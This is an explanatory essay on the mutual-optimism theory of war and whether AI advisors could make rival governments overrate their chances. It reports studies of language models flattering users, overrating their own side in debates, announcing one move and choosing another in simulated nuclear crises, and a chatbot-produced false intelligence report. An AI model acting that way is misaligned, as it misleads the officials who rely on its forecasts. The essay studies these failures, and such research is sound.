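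Fey and Ramsay objected to this kind of model. Once D refuses 0.3, S knows that D is strong. S would then much rather concede 0.7 and keep 0.3 than fight a war worth 0.1, but the rules of the game do not allow it. S is no longer optimistic by the time the war starts, so they attribute the war to the rule rather than to optimism.

Slantchev and Tarar replied that this depends on D having only two possible strengths, and they added a third. If D might win with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, S may begin with an offer that only the weakest type would accept. A refusal rules out that type, but S can remain optimistic. It may still think the middle type likely enough that, if it could make a second offer, it would again offer too little for the strongest.

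### Can one side impose peace?

Slantchev and Tarar's more serious objection was that the theorem rules out war for a reason unrelated to beliefs. Suppose everyone knows that two countries, S and D, are equally likely to win and that war would do each of them damage worth a quarter of the disputed good. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to each. The proposed settlement gives S 0.8 and D 0.2, so D would rather fight. But in Fey and Ramsay's model war happens only if both sides stand firm, and S can choose to negotiate instead. S then gets peace without conceding anything, on terms that D considers worse than war.

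They found the same problem with the hotline. When they let S reopen talks after every refusal, every equilibrium was peaceful and the border never moved. S had no reason to offer D anything, since D could not start a war unless S let a refusal stand. They think a real D would lose patience and attack.

The danger of war also affects what the two sides can learn from each other. Alice could treat Bob's agreement to trade as good evidence of his confidence, because he gained nothing by bluffing. In a crisis, a weak state has a strong incentive to look willing to fight, since it might win concessions that way. A show of resolve is therefore poor evidence of strength unless it is risky enough to deter a bluffer.

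Fey and Ramsay had anticipated part of this. In 2007 they gave an example to show why they fixed the settlement terms in advance. If a country that stands firm gets everything from one that negotiates, both stand firm and fight even when both know the exact odds, so optimism plays no part in the war. They chose their assumptions to exclude such cases and did not claim that every crisis satisfied those assumptions.

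That defence keeps the theorem valid but limits the cases it covers. A country under attack can always give in, but only on the attacker's terms. The theorem applies to wars that either side could stop without further loss, and few crises between hostile states meet that condition.

### Wars that one side can start

Fey and Ramsay (2011) responded to the criticism in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*. They called their earlier setting a thought experiment and turned to wars that either side can start alone. They reached much the same conclusion about mutual optimism, but this time because one side's optimism is enough to start a war.

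In one example, two countries share a good equally, and either can attack. A new kind of weapon has appeared, and each country secretly has the weapon, only a defence against it, or neither, with equal probability. The table gives the first country's chance of winning.

| First country has | Second has the weapon | Second has the defence | Second has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
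| The defence | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Judging only by its own secret, a country with the weapon or the defence puts its chance of winning at about 0.57. If fighting lowers its payoff by 0.05, attacking looks slightly better than keeping half, so both kinds of country are optimistic. A country with neither puts its chance at 0.37 and is not optimistic.

In the only equilibrium, countries with the weapon attack and the others do not. When both countries have the defence, both are optimistic but they stay at peace. The defence helps only against a country with the weapon, which will attack anyway. So a country with the defence should consider only the cases where its own decision matters, which are those where its rival has the defence or nothing. In those cases its chance of winning is 0.5, which is too low to make war worth fighting. A country with the weapon also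 attacks a country that has neither the weapon nor the defence, even though the victim is pessimistic.

In a second example, two pessimistic countries can go to war. Each country is one of three types. The two stronger types have a 0.65 chance of beating the third, vulnerable type, and all other pairings are even. If war costs 0.1, no type expects to gain from it on average. One equilibrium is peaceful, but in another both stronger types attack. Each expects its rival to attack unless that rival is vulnerable, so its own choice affects whether war happens only when the rival is vulnerable, and in that case it gains by attacking. In this equilibrium, war breaks out in eight of the nine possible pairings.

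Fey and Ramsay built on such cases to reach two general results for wars that one side can start. First, if one country is optimistic in any possible circumstance, every equilibrium in pure strategies (those without deliberate randomising) carries some risk of war. Second, no equilibrium has war only when both countries are optimistic. They compare this to an office shared by two students, where the light is often on when both are in, but either could have switched it on alone.

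They add that if both countries are optimistic and at peace, giving one of them full information will produce a war. In the weapon example, two countries that both have only the defence are at peace. Suppose the first country learns everything and the second knows this. The first will now never attack a country that has the defence, since it would know it had at best an even chance of winning. The second can therefore no longer assume that a rival with the weapon would have attacked anyway, which was its reason for caution. Its average chance of winning is 0.57 again, so it attacks.

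Fey and Ramsay also criticize Slantchev and Tarar's definitions in their 2011 paper. D knows its true odds, so they think it can't sensibly be called optimistic. S counts as optimistic when $q$ is below $k$, the same threshold at which it starts to risk war, so the link between optimism and war is true by definition. When they make D very slightly uncertain about S's strength, mutual optimism and war no longer match exactly, because a weak D must then sometimes refuse and fight too.

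These are good objections to the claim that war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic, but they do less to weaken the argument that S gambles on D being weak. As D's uncertainty shrinks to nothing, so does the chance that a weak D fights, and the result returns to Slantchev and Tarar's. A rational S that believes D is probably weak will make an offer that a strong D refuses, whether or not that belief is called optimism.

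### Missing what a rival's resolve reveals

All these models assume that leaders draw the right conclusion from a rival's behaviour. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) drops that assumption. Its players know how often rivals are strong and how often wars are won, but fail to connect the two. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect and have long studied it in auctions and elsewhere.

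In its simplest example, each country has either rich resources or none, with equal probability, and the winner of a war takes the resources of both, less a cost. Suppose rich resources are worth 100, a rich country beats a poor one 80% of the time, countries of the same kind have even chances, and the winner bears a cost of 40. A poor country that reasons correctly sees that only a rich rival is worth conquering, and that it would beat a rich rival only 20% of the time. It expects to lose 4 by fighting, so it prefers peace. A poor country that neglects the correlation between its chance of winning and the spoils multiplies its average chance of winning, 35%, by the average spoils, 50 less the cost of 40. It expects to gain 3.5, so it prefers war.

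The paper proves that the mistake raises the expected value of war whenever a player's chance of victory rises with its own strength and the spoils rise with the rival's strength. A partial version of the mistake has a smaller effect in the same direction. The result concerns what players expect from war and does not predict when they will fight. However, Fey and Ramsay's theorem does not allow for this mistake, because its inattentive leaders may ignore bad news but still understand what the rival's choice to fight implies.

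Even a leader who tries to infer an enemy's strength from its willingness to stand firm may find it hard, because countries also stand firm for other reasons. Debs (2020) argues in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* that mutual optimism is still a rationalist explanation of war, given how hard it is to infer an enemy's motives.

A small change to the dice game illustrates the point, though it is not his model. Suppose each player has an even chance of being an enthusiast, who enjoys the game so much that they play whatever they roll, while ordinary players play only with a 5 or a 6. Alice is an ordinary player with a 5, and Bob agrees to play. The odds are three to one that Bob is an enthusiast, so she expects to gain 0.25 before the cost, and she plays. If Bob is also an ordinary player with a 5 or a 6, he plays too, and both have good reason to be optimistic.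 They have both reasoned correctly and started from the same beliefs about the game.

Debs reads 1914 differently from Fey and Ramsay. Fey and Ramsay prefer to explain the war by a commitment problem, which Moltke's fear of Russia suggests, partly because they think historians should favour logically consistent explanations. Debs asks when leaders on both sides of a crisis come to see the other's actions as a declaration of war. If fear can prompt a mobilisation as easily as confidence can, a government that sees its rival mobilise learns little about how strong the rival believes itself to be.

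### What an AI advisor would have to do

An AI advisor that was merely inaccurate would not lead the leaders in Fey and Ramsay's theorem to war. If both leaders knew how often each side's advisor was wrong, they would treat its forecasts as noisy signals, and each would still take the other's willingness to fight as bad news about their own chances. The theorem would fail only if the advisor undermined one of its assumptions.

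An AI advisor could make a leader certain of something false. Suppose it produced a list of scenarios that left out the enemy's secret ally, and the leader took the list as complete. The leader would have ruled out the true state of the world, and no later reasoning about the enemy's behaviour could bring the ally back into consideration. If the advisor had given the ally even a small chance, the leader could still have learned of it from that behaviour. An advisor could also produce the overlapping errors of the air-defence example if it reported the dangers it had ruled out but not the ones it had failed to rule out.

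AI advisors could also give the two sides different priors. Two systems trained on different records of past wars might differ about which of two evenly matched armies usually wins, much as Alice and Bob differed about ties. If each government trusted its own system and thought the rival's was wrong, it could watch the rival confidently prepare for war and learn nothing from that confidence. How much each government trusts its system would then matter as much as what the system forecasts.

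An AI advisor could also stop a leader from learning from the rival's resolve. It might compare the two armies in March and give the same odds in June, even though the rival has since refused every demand and called up its reserves. Human staff could also commit correlation neglect by reading the odds off a screen and treating the rival's conduct as a separate matter. As in the example of careless Bob, only one side has to make this mistake.

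In Slantchev and Tarar's model, the advisor would need to do much less to cause a war. Suppose D is strong with probability 0.7, so a well-informed S offers 0.7 of the good and there is no war. If the advisor put the probability at 0.6, it would be off by only 0.1, but S would cut its offer to 0.3 and the true chance of war would rise to 70%. Even an accurate advisor would not guarantee peace. If the probability really were 0.6, S would also offer 0.3, and the chance of war would be 60%.

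## Do AI systems overrate the side they advise?

In the last example, an error of only 0.1 in an AI advisor's estimate caused a war. If such errors were random, they would make governments too pessimistic as often as too optimistic. They are more dangerous if they usually favour the user's own side, because two rivals that each have an advisor will then both tend to overrate their chances. No published experiment seems to have put AI systems on opposite sides of a military dispute and asked each for its side's chance of winning. The closest experiment used formal debates.

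### Debates that both sides expected to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, arranged debates between ten large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The ten included OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each debate, one model argued for a policy motion and the other against it, in an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. Both models wrote each speech at the same time, so they could read only the speeches from earlier rounds. After every speech, each model privately estimated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100, and explained the number.

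With this design, nobody has to decide who won in order to detect overconfidence, because any excess optimism in the two estimates reveals it.

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four versions. In the first, different models faced each other. In the second, each model faced a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable. In the third, each model was also told that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. In the fourth, equally capable copies again faced each other, but they could see each other's estimates. The table gives the average estimates, with excess optimism calculated from the closing ones.

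| Version | Opening estimate | Closing estimate | Excess optimism at the close | Debates with both sides above 75% at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 0.67 | 61.7% |
| Copies, told they were equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 0.50 | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the odds were exactly even | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0.14 | 0% |
| Copies, with estimates visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% | 0.48 | 33.3% |

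If two governments were as optimistic about a war as the different models were about their debates, no settlement would satisfy both unless they expected their combined costs of fighting to be at least two-thirds of the value of what was at stake.

The models' rise in confidence during the debates is harder to justify than their high initial confidence. By then each model had read the opponent's case, and reading a competent opponent should not make both sides more confident. Each had also just written a speech that the opponent had not yet answered, much as a general staff knows its own plan in detail and the enemy's only in outline. That might explain some of the overconfidence, but it does not explain why confidence grew, because each model had the same advantage in every round.

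In Fey and Ramsay's theorem, a rival's confidence is a reason to think one's own chances are worse. In the version with visible estimates, the models could see that an equally capable opponent also expected to win, yet their average estimates still rose by almost 11 points. They may have had some reason to discount the opponent's estimate, since it could be a bluff. When a model's private reasoning contained a number, that number differed from its stated estimate in 20.4% of cases in this version, compared with 9.4% when different models debated with private estimates.

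People overrate themselves in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of American college debaters, who on average put their chances of winning at 65%. But the students' estimates varied far more than the models', with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with about 8 for the models in mixed pairs. Some students must have been pessimistic, and there is more room for a deal when either side is pessimistic.

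### What carries over to an advisor

Debating models rate their own performance, while an advisor would rate the prospects of a government and its army. The two tasks are more alike if the advisor helped write the war plan and then has to judge whether it will work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were systematically overconfident when they predicted their own success. Showing them a proposed solution before they judged it did not improve their calibration and may have worsened it.

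The debaters' instructions also ordered them to win. A staff officer might ask for a neutral assessment, which could remove much of the bias. Results from other experiments are mixed on whether a stake in the outcome is enough to bias a model. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), researchers told each model after a contest that it had won and, separately, that it had lost, whatever the real result. When told they had won, the models tended to credit their own performance. But in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), where models had a share in the goods they were dividing, some divisions favoured the model's own role and others came at its expense.

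The models also differed. Prasad and Nguyen write that all ten began overconfident, but their figures show that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash put its chances against a copy of itself at 43% on average. Their AI judges awarded about 70% of the debates to the side opposing the motion, so a high estimate from that side may have been reasonable. But the judges were inconsistent, and a real advantage for one side should have lowered the other side's estimate by the same amount.

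The debates between copies of the same model suggest that two governments could buy the same system and still receive incompatible forecasts. The copies had the same training and read the same transcript, but by the end their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to about 150%. The bias was therefore tied to the side each copy had to argue.

All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2026. Related work suggests that overconfidence persists. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested Qwen, Ministral and Llama models on questions with known answers, and even the best-calibrated set-up overstated its accuracy by 31 points. Debate also made confidence a poorer guide to correctness. On one set of hard questions, the Qwen model was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when it corrected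 itself alone, but only 1.4 points more confident after debating copies of itself.

Debate also had benefits in *CRAwDAD* (2025), where two models discussed a problem until they agreed on an answer. Their confidence rose sharply, and a model persuaded by its partner was likely to become considerably more confident. But in 577 cases the first model had been more than 90% sure of a wrong answer and its partner corrected it. Those models were looking for a shared answer and could gain by changing their minds, whereas a debater trying to win cannot.

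### Telling users what they want to hear

An advisor could also favour its own government because it favours whoever is asking. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear, and ordinary training may encourage it. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of such comparisons released by Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both the people and the automated scorers trained on their choices sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one.

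Researchers disagree about whether training on human ratings is the only source of sycophancy. Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models that had not yet gone through this training, but a later test of OpenAI's models did not reproduce the result. If the ratings are a major source, an AI military advisor could pick up a national bias in the same way, because the officers rating its answers during training might prefer those favorable to their own forces. No study has tested this possibility.

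*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews several ways to measure sycophancy. The simplest is to state an opinion, ask a question with two possible answers, and count how often the model picks the answer that matches the opinion. A model that ignored the user's opinion would match it about half the time. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which used philosophical questions, Google's Gemma 2 27B matched it 59.7% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B 84%.

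Other tests put models under pressure. In one experiment, asking "Are you sure?" after a model had answered worsened the performance of all ten models tested. The SYCON Bench benchmark measures how quickly a model changes its position as a user keeps pushing.

The closest measurement to mutual optimism comes from a study of moral conflicts. Researchers presented 11 models with each side of the conflicts, and in 48% of cases the models affirmed whichever side the user took. Two people in the same dispute could therefore each be told they were right. If a model did this with military forecasts, both governments could be told they would win. However, it is easier to tell both sides they are right than to give both a high probability of winning, and there is no direct evidence on whether models do this with forecasts.

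*Locating Sycophancy* reviews research showing that a simple statement of the user's opinion reliably produces sycophancy, while a user's claim to be an expert makes little difference. A minister's rank might therefore influence the forecast less than a staff officer's habit of starting questions with "we believe that the enemy will collapse quickly."

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) points out that sycophancy is hard to measure when there is no right answer to compare with. A forecast of a war has no right answer until the war is fought. But a government could still test its AI advisor with the method Friedman used on officials. It could ask one copy for the government's chance of winning, then give another copy the same facts, brief it as the enemy's advisor, and ask for the enemy's chance. If the two chances regularly added up to more than 100%, the advisor would be favoring its user.

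### Do newer models flatter less?

The evidence does not show that newer models are much less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that every model gave users more considerations for their views than against them. The earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the increase is too small to distinguish from chance.

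*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations that tempted the model to flatter and 110 in which the user deserved support. By default, the models were often sycophantic and rarely too cold. About 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply. A crisis can last for weeks, and a staff would probably consult its advisor many times, so testing only the first reply would miss much of the danger.

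*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini, found a low average sycophancy score across 8,830 responses. Responses that scored worse for sycophancy also tended to score worse for truthfulness. This is weak evidence that flattery makes forecasts less accurate, because the same judge gave both scores at the same time and found almost no untruthful answers. The low average shows how much conclusions about sycophancy in newer models depend on the test. None of these studies asked a model to assess the prospects of the user's own country.

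### Misjudging a rival's next move

Sycophancy and overconfidence concern how an advisor judges its own side, but war can also follow from errors about the rival's resolve. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recorded such errors in a simulated nuclear crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model forecast the rival's next move, announced its own intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

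Claude's forecasts missed the rival's actual move by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 usually underestimated its rival's aggression, by 43 points on average, while Gemini overestimated it by 55 points and Claude showed little bias either way.

These results do not support the idea that every AI system is optimistic about its rivals. A government advised by a model like GPT-5.2 might demand too much because it expected the other side to back down, while one advised by a model like Gemini might concede too much, or attack first because it expected an attack. But when the models did underrate a rival, their errors were large, averaging 135 points for GPT-5.2 and more than 170 for the other two.

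Some of the worst errors came in games with a deadline. In one, Claude was close to complete victory a turn before the end. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out. Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve and forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini forecast a conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced, but GPT-5.2 chose a wide nuclear campaign.

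These models closely tracked what a rival's conduct revealed, unlike a leader who ignores it. But they mistakenly treated the rival's earlier restraint as a fixed trait, although the rival had not yet faced certain defeat. A human staff could easily make the same mistake.

In another game that Payne counts as a dramatic failure, Gemini forecast a nuclear threat and full nuclear war followed. But by his own account, GPT-5.2 had chosen only a final nuclear warning, which the game's random accident rule turned into war, so Gemini's forecast of the decision was fairly close.

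### What role-play can show

Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", and the models in them played leaders rather than advisors. The instructions assigned them national profiles and leadership styles, such as a taste for risk. A model told to play a bold leader will produce bold reasoning, which is weak evidence of the odds it would give a staff officer. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Each pair of different models played only six games.

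In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by using real countries and many repetitions. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models, five times each, what a given state should do. In the scenarios about escalation, they changed only the state that the model was advising. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea, 20% when they advised Pakistan and about 10% when they advised the United States.

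The advice therefore depended on who was asking, but this is not necessarily bias. Jensen and colleagues note that some states, such as Pakistan, threaten early nuclear use as a matter of doctrine, so different advice for different states may be correct. Their benchmark has no right answers and no human responses for comparison. It also never has a model estimate who would win, so it cannot show whether any model overrates its client.

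The variation across repeated runs matters more for mutual optimism. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Such inconsistency could create optimism even in a system that was unbiased on average. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war, and an advisor gives its user's side a 40% chance half the time and a 60% chance the other half. A staff that asks twice and reports the better answer will report 60% three times out of four, and 55% on average. If the rival's staff does the same, the two governments' estimates will add up to 110% on average. Nobody has measured how often staffs would do this, but people who want a particular answer have an obvious reason to ask again.

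### When the estimate shapes the advice

*The Prompt War* had models score the case for an invasion, and it also shows how much a higher stated chance of victory changes the score. Its 640 short scenarios cover five types of conflict and every combination of seven factors, each set high or low. One factor was analysts' estimate of the chance of a quick victory, which was either at least 70% or at most 30%.

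For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the higher chance of victory added about 23 points to a score out of 100. Only strong domestic support had a larger effect, at about 26 points. Heavy military losses, civilian deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered the score by 6 to 9 points. The factors reinforced each other. A high chance of victory added 31 points when the public supported the war and 15 when it did not.

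If these effects carried over to a real staff, an inflated forecast would do the most harm in a country where war was already popular. The model also gave more weight to costs when victory looked likely, which would partly offset the effect. The experiment used only two settings for the chance of victory, so it does not show how much an estimate inflated by 10 points would change the advice.

The result depends heavily on the model. When the researchers repeated the experiment for one type of conflict with four other models, a high chance of victory raised the score by 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 4 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.0 and less than 2 for GPT-4o, which almost never recommended invasion. It lowered the score by nearly 8 points for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The paper describes the results as remarkably consistent across models, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. All five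 models are several generations old. The safest conclusion is that an inflated estimate strongly affects the advice of some systems, so a government would have to test its own.

### Can prompts or training remove the bias?

The strongest evidence that the bias can shrink comes from the debate experiment. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average opening estimate fell to 50%, and no debate ended with both sides above 75%. But they could give the models that number only because the debaters were identical, and nobody can tell an advisor the true odds of a war.

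A remedy that does not require knowing the odds worked less well. Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider both why they would win and why their opponent could. The models' estimates of their own chances then rose only 3 points during the debate, from 67% to 70%, instead of the usual 10 or 11, but this still left excess optimism of about 0.4. Telling models that they faced a highly skilled opponent also slowed the rise, to about 7 points, but did not lower the opening estimate.

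A prompt can also overcorrect. *FIGS* told its eight models to put accuracy first, and all eight became less sycophantic. But across all the conversations, seven of them failed significantly more often to give users the support they deserved, and about half of these new failures were severe. An advisor that overcorrected in the same way might underrate its own side. That would reduce mutual optimism, but a government that feared being talked into needless concessions might refuse to use such a prompt.

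Asking a model to reflect on its own limits does not guarantee that it will avoid overconfidence. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote in its reasoning that its analytical approach "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics", but it chose a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, are more optimistic and conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. They ran a 14-day wargame in which a small model, Mistral-7B, played eight nations. The average escalation score fell by 28% when they told the model to write down strategies for achieving its aims without provoking unwanted reactions, by 57% when they told it to consider ways to de-escalate, and by 48% when they made its output less random.

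Their wargame measured aggressive moves rather than forecasts of victory, and used one model, with ten runs of each set-up. Less randomness would make an advisor's answers more consistent but would not correct an error that was always in the same direction. Since a short instruction had a large effect, a staff that wanted a confident case for war could also write an instruction that favoured one.

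Training could make the correction harder to leave out. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a method that rewards models for stating confidence that matches how often they are right, and for using other models' confidence properly. This training requires questions with known answers, which are plentiful in mathematics and general knowledge but very rare for wars between particular states.

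A government could also give the opposing case to a separate system. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Americans judged claims about COVID-19 after either consulting a single AI advisor or reading a debate between two AI systems. The debate made them more accurate and better calibrated, even when they already held strong beliefs. This is encouraging for a war council willing to hear one system argue the enemy's side, but researchers could check the claims in the study, and the participants weren't under the pressure of telling a head of government that the war plan would probably fail.

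## Would leaders trust AI advisors more than they should?

An AI advisor that overrates its own side makes war more likely only if leaders believe it. Suppose two rivals would each put their chance of victory at 0.5 on their own, and each has an advisor that puts it at 0.7. If each leader averages the two numbers, both arrive at 0.6, and because their estimates sum to 1.2, excess optimism is 0.2. If each adopts the advisor's number, excess optimism is 0.4. If war would cost the two sides a combined 0.3, they can still find a settlement in the first case but not in the second, although the advisors are equally wrong in both. In this example, the settlement disappears once both leaders give their advisors more than three-quarters of the weight.

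Most research on military AI concerns the battlefield. In *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, Toni Erskine and Steven Miller (2024) examined the choice of whether to fight at all, and listed automation bias and the displacement of human judgement among the main risks. In *Promise or Peril?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, McCauley (2026) expects AI to change how leaders think about war and decide whether to wage it. No published experiment seems to have tested heads of government, so the evidence comes from volunteers, cadets and a few reported incidents.

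### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Psychologists call it an error of commission when people act on wrong advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. A war council could make either error, by believing a mistaken forecast of quick victory or by overlooking a danger that its AI advisor did not flag.

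Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people prefer their own judgement to a machine's despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Faulty automated identification by Patriot missile systems contributed to the deaths, as did an established practice of relying on the automated settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

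More accurate AI advisors do not necessarily solve the problem of overtrust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. A staff whose advisor has been right about fuel supplies and troop movements for two years has good reason to trust it on those subjects, but may mistakenly extend the same trust to its forecast of how a war would end.

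### Nine thousand people and some aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify military aircraft. Participants used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then classified ten more aircraft with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.

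After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected trust in AI to rise and then fall as people learn more about it. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would trust it too much because they think they understand it but haven't learned where it fails, and people who know a lot would rely on it about as much as it deserves. The results broadly fitted this pattern. People with the least background in AI were slightly more averse to its advice, automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, and it levelled off among those with the most.

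Many leaders probably belong in the middle group. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said before he took office that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. A politician can use a chatbot every day for such work without knowing how well it assesses a rival's army.

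The finding is less solid for experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI. Horowitz and Kahn also compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so the results do not prove that teaching someone a little about AI makes them more gullible.

### Are soldiers more careful?

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The accuracy results come from the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

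| | West Point cadets | Young, university-educated public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way. Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education and exposure to AI can help officers rely on it sensibly, but say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

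Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. The public's practice score was barely higher than the 50% they would have got by guessing whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile, and people who are guessing have a good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and background in AI and attitudes to it. But they could not adjust for every difference between the groups. The cadets, who volunteered in return for a little course credit, may have taken a military exercise more seriously than members of the public answering a survey.

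The published counts make it doubtful that the high rates of rejected advice show people distrusting AI far more often than they defer to it, as Kahn and colleagues conclude. The 702 members of the public each did five easy rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 trials. The comparison uses 1,592 trials, so it seems to include nearly every easy round with AI advice, even those in which correct advice matched the participant's first answer and there was nothing to change. If so, much of the apparent distrust was participants agreeing with the AI.

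Background in AI made no significant difference to who followed wrong advice in this smaller comparison, so the study did not reproduce the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn found. The source of the advice also made little difference, as cadets changed their answers after 6.5% of recommendations from AI and 6.1% of those from a human analyst.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the experimenters called the source of the advice extensively tested (8.5%) as when they called it still in testing (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good judgement, and it is sensible to trust a tested system more. However, the description had no connection with accuracy, since the experimenters had chosen right and wrong advice at random. The cadets had no way to know that, just as an officer who takes a supplier's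 word about an advisor's testing has no way to know whether the description reflects its accuracy.

Horowitz and Kahn chose the aircraft task partly because fairly junior personnel do such work, rather than White House officials. A head of government weighing a war has days instead of seconds and many people to consult, but has no picture that a careful person could study to find the right answer.

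### Does agreement make people surer?

Advice can also make leaders more confident in views they already hold. Several recent experiments have examined whether sycophantic chatbots have this effect on users.

*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the challenging one highly biased.

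In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect in personal quarrels. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed how an AI system can make even a careful reasoner overconfident. They had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers with help from an AI system. In the classic version of this puzzle, the player sees 2, 4, 6 and may guess that the numbers must rise by two. If a helper then offers 10, 12, 14 and 20, 22, 24, the player grows more confident because both examples fit the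 guess. But both also fit the broader rule that the numbers must only rise, so they don't help the player tell which rule is right. In the experiment, an ordinary language model inflated people's confidence and hindered discovery about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. People who saw unbiased examples found the rule five times as often.

A staff officer who suspects that an enemy's morale is low could be misled in the same way. If the officer asked for evidence, an advisor might supply accurate reports of desertions. Each report would make the officer more confident, even though it would be just as likely if the enemy's army were sound apart from a few bad units.

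The effect was in the same direction in all these experiments, but the participants were members of the public and none had to forecast a war. The most worrying result for governments is that people did not notice the bias in an advisor that agreed with them, because a leader who noticed it could correct for it.

### The Chinese ship

An incident in 2026 showed how an AI error can reach military commanders. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN on 18 September that American forces had prepared that spring to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The United States was at war with Iran, and an intelligence report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with an AI chatbot.

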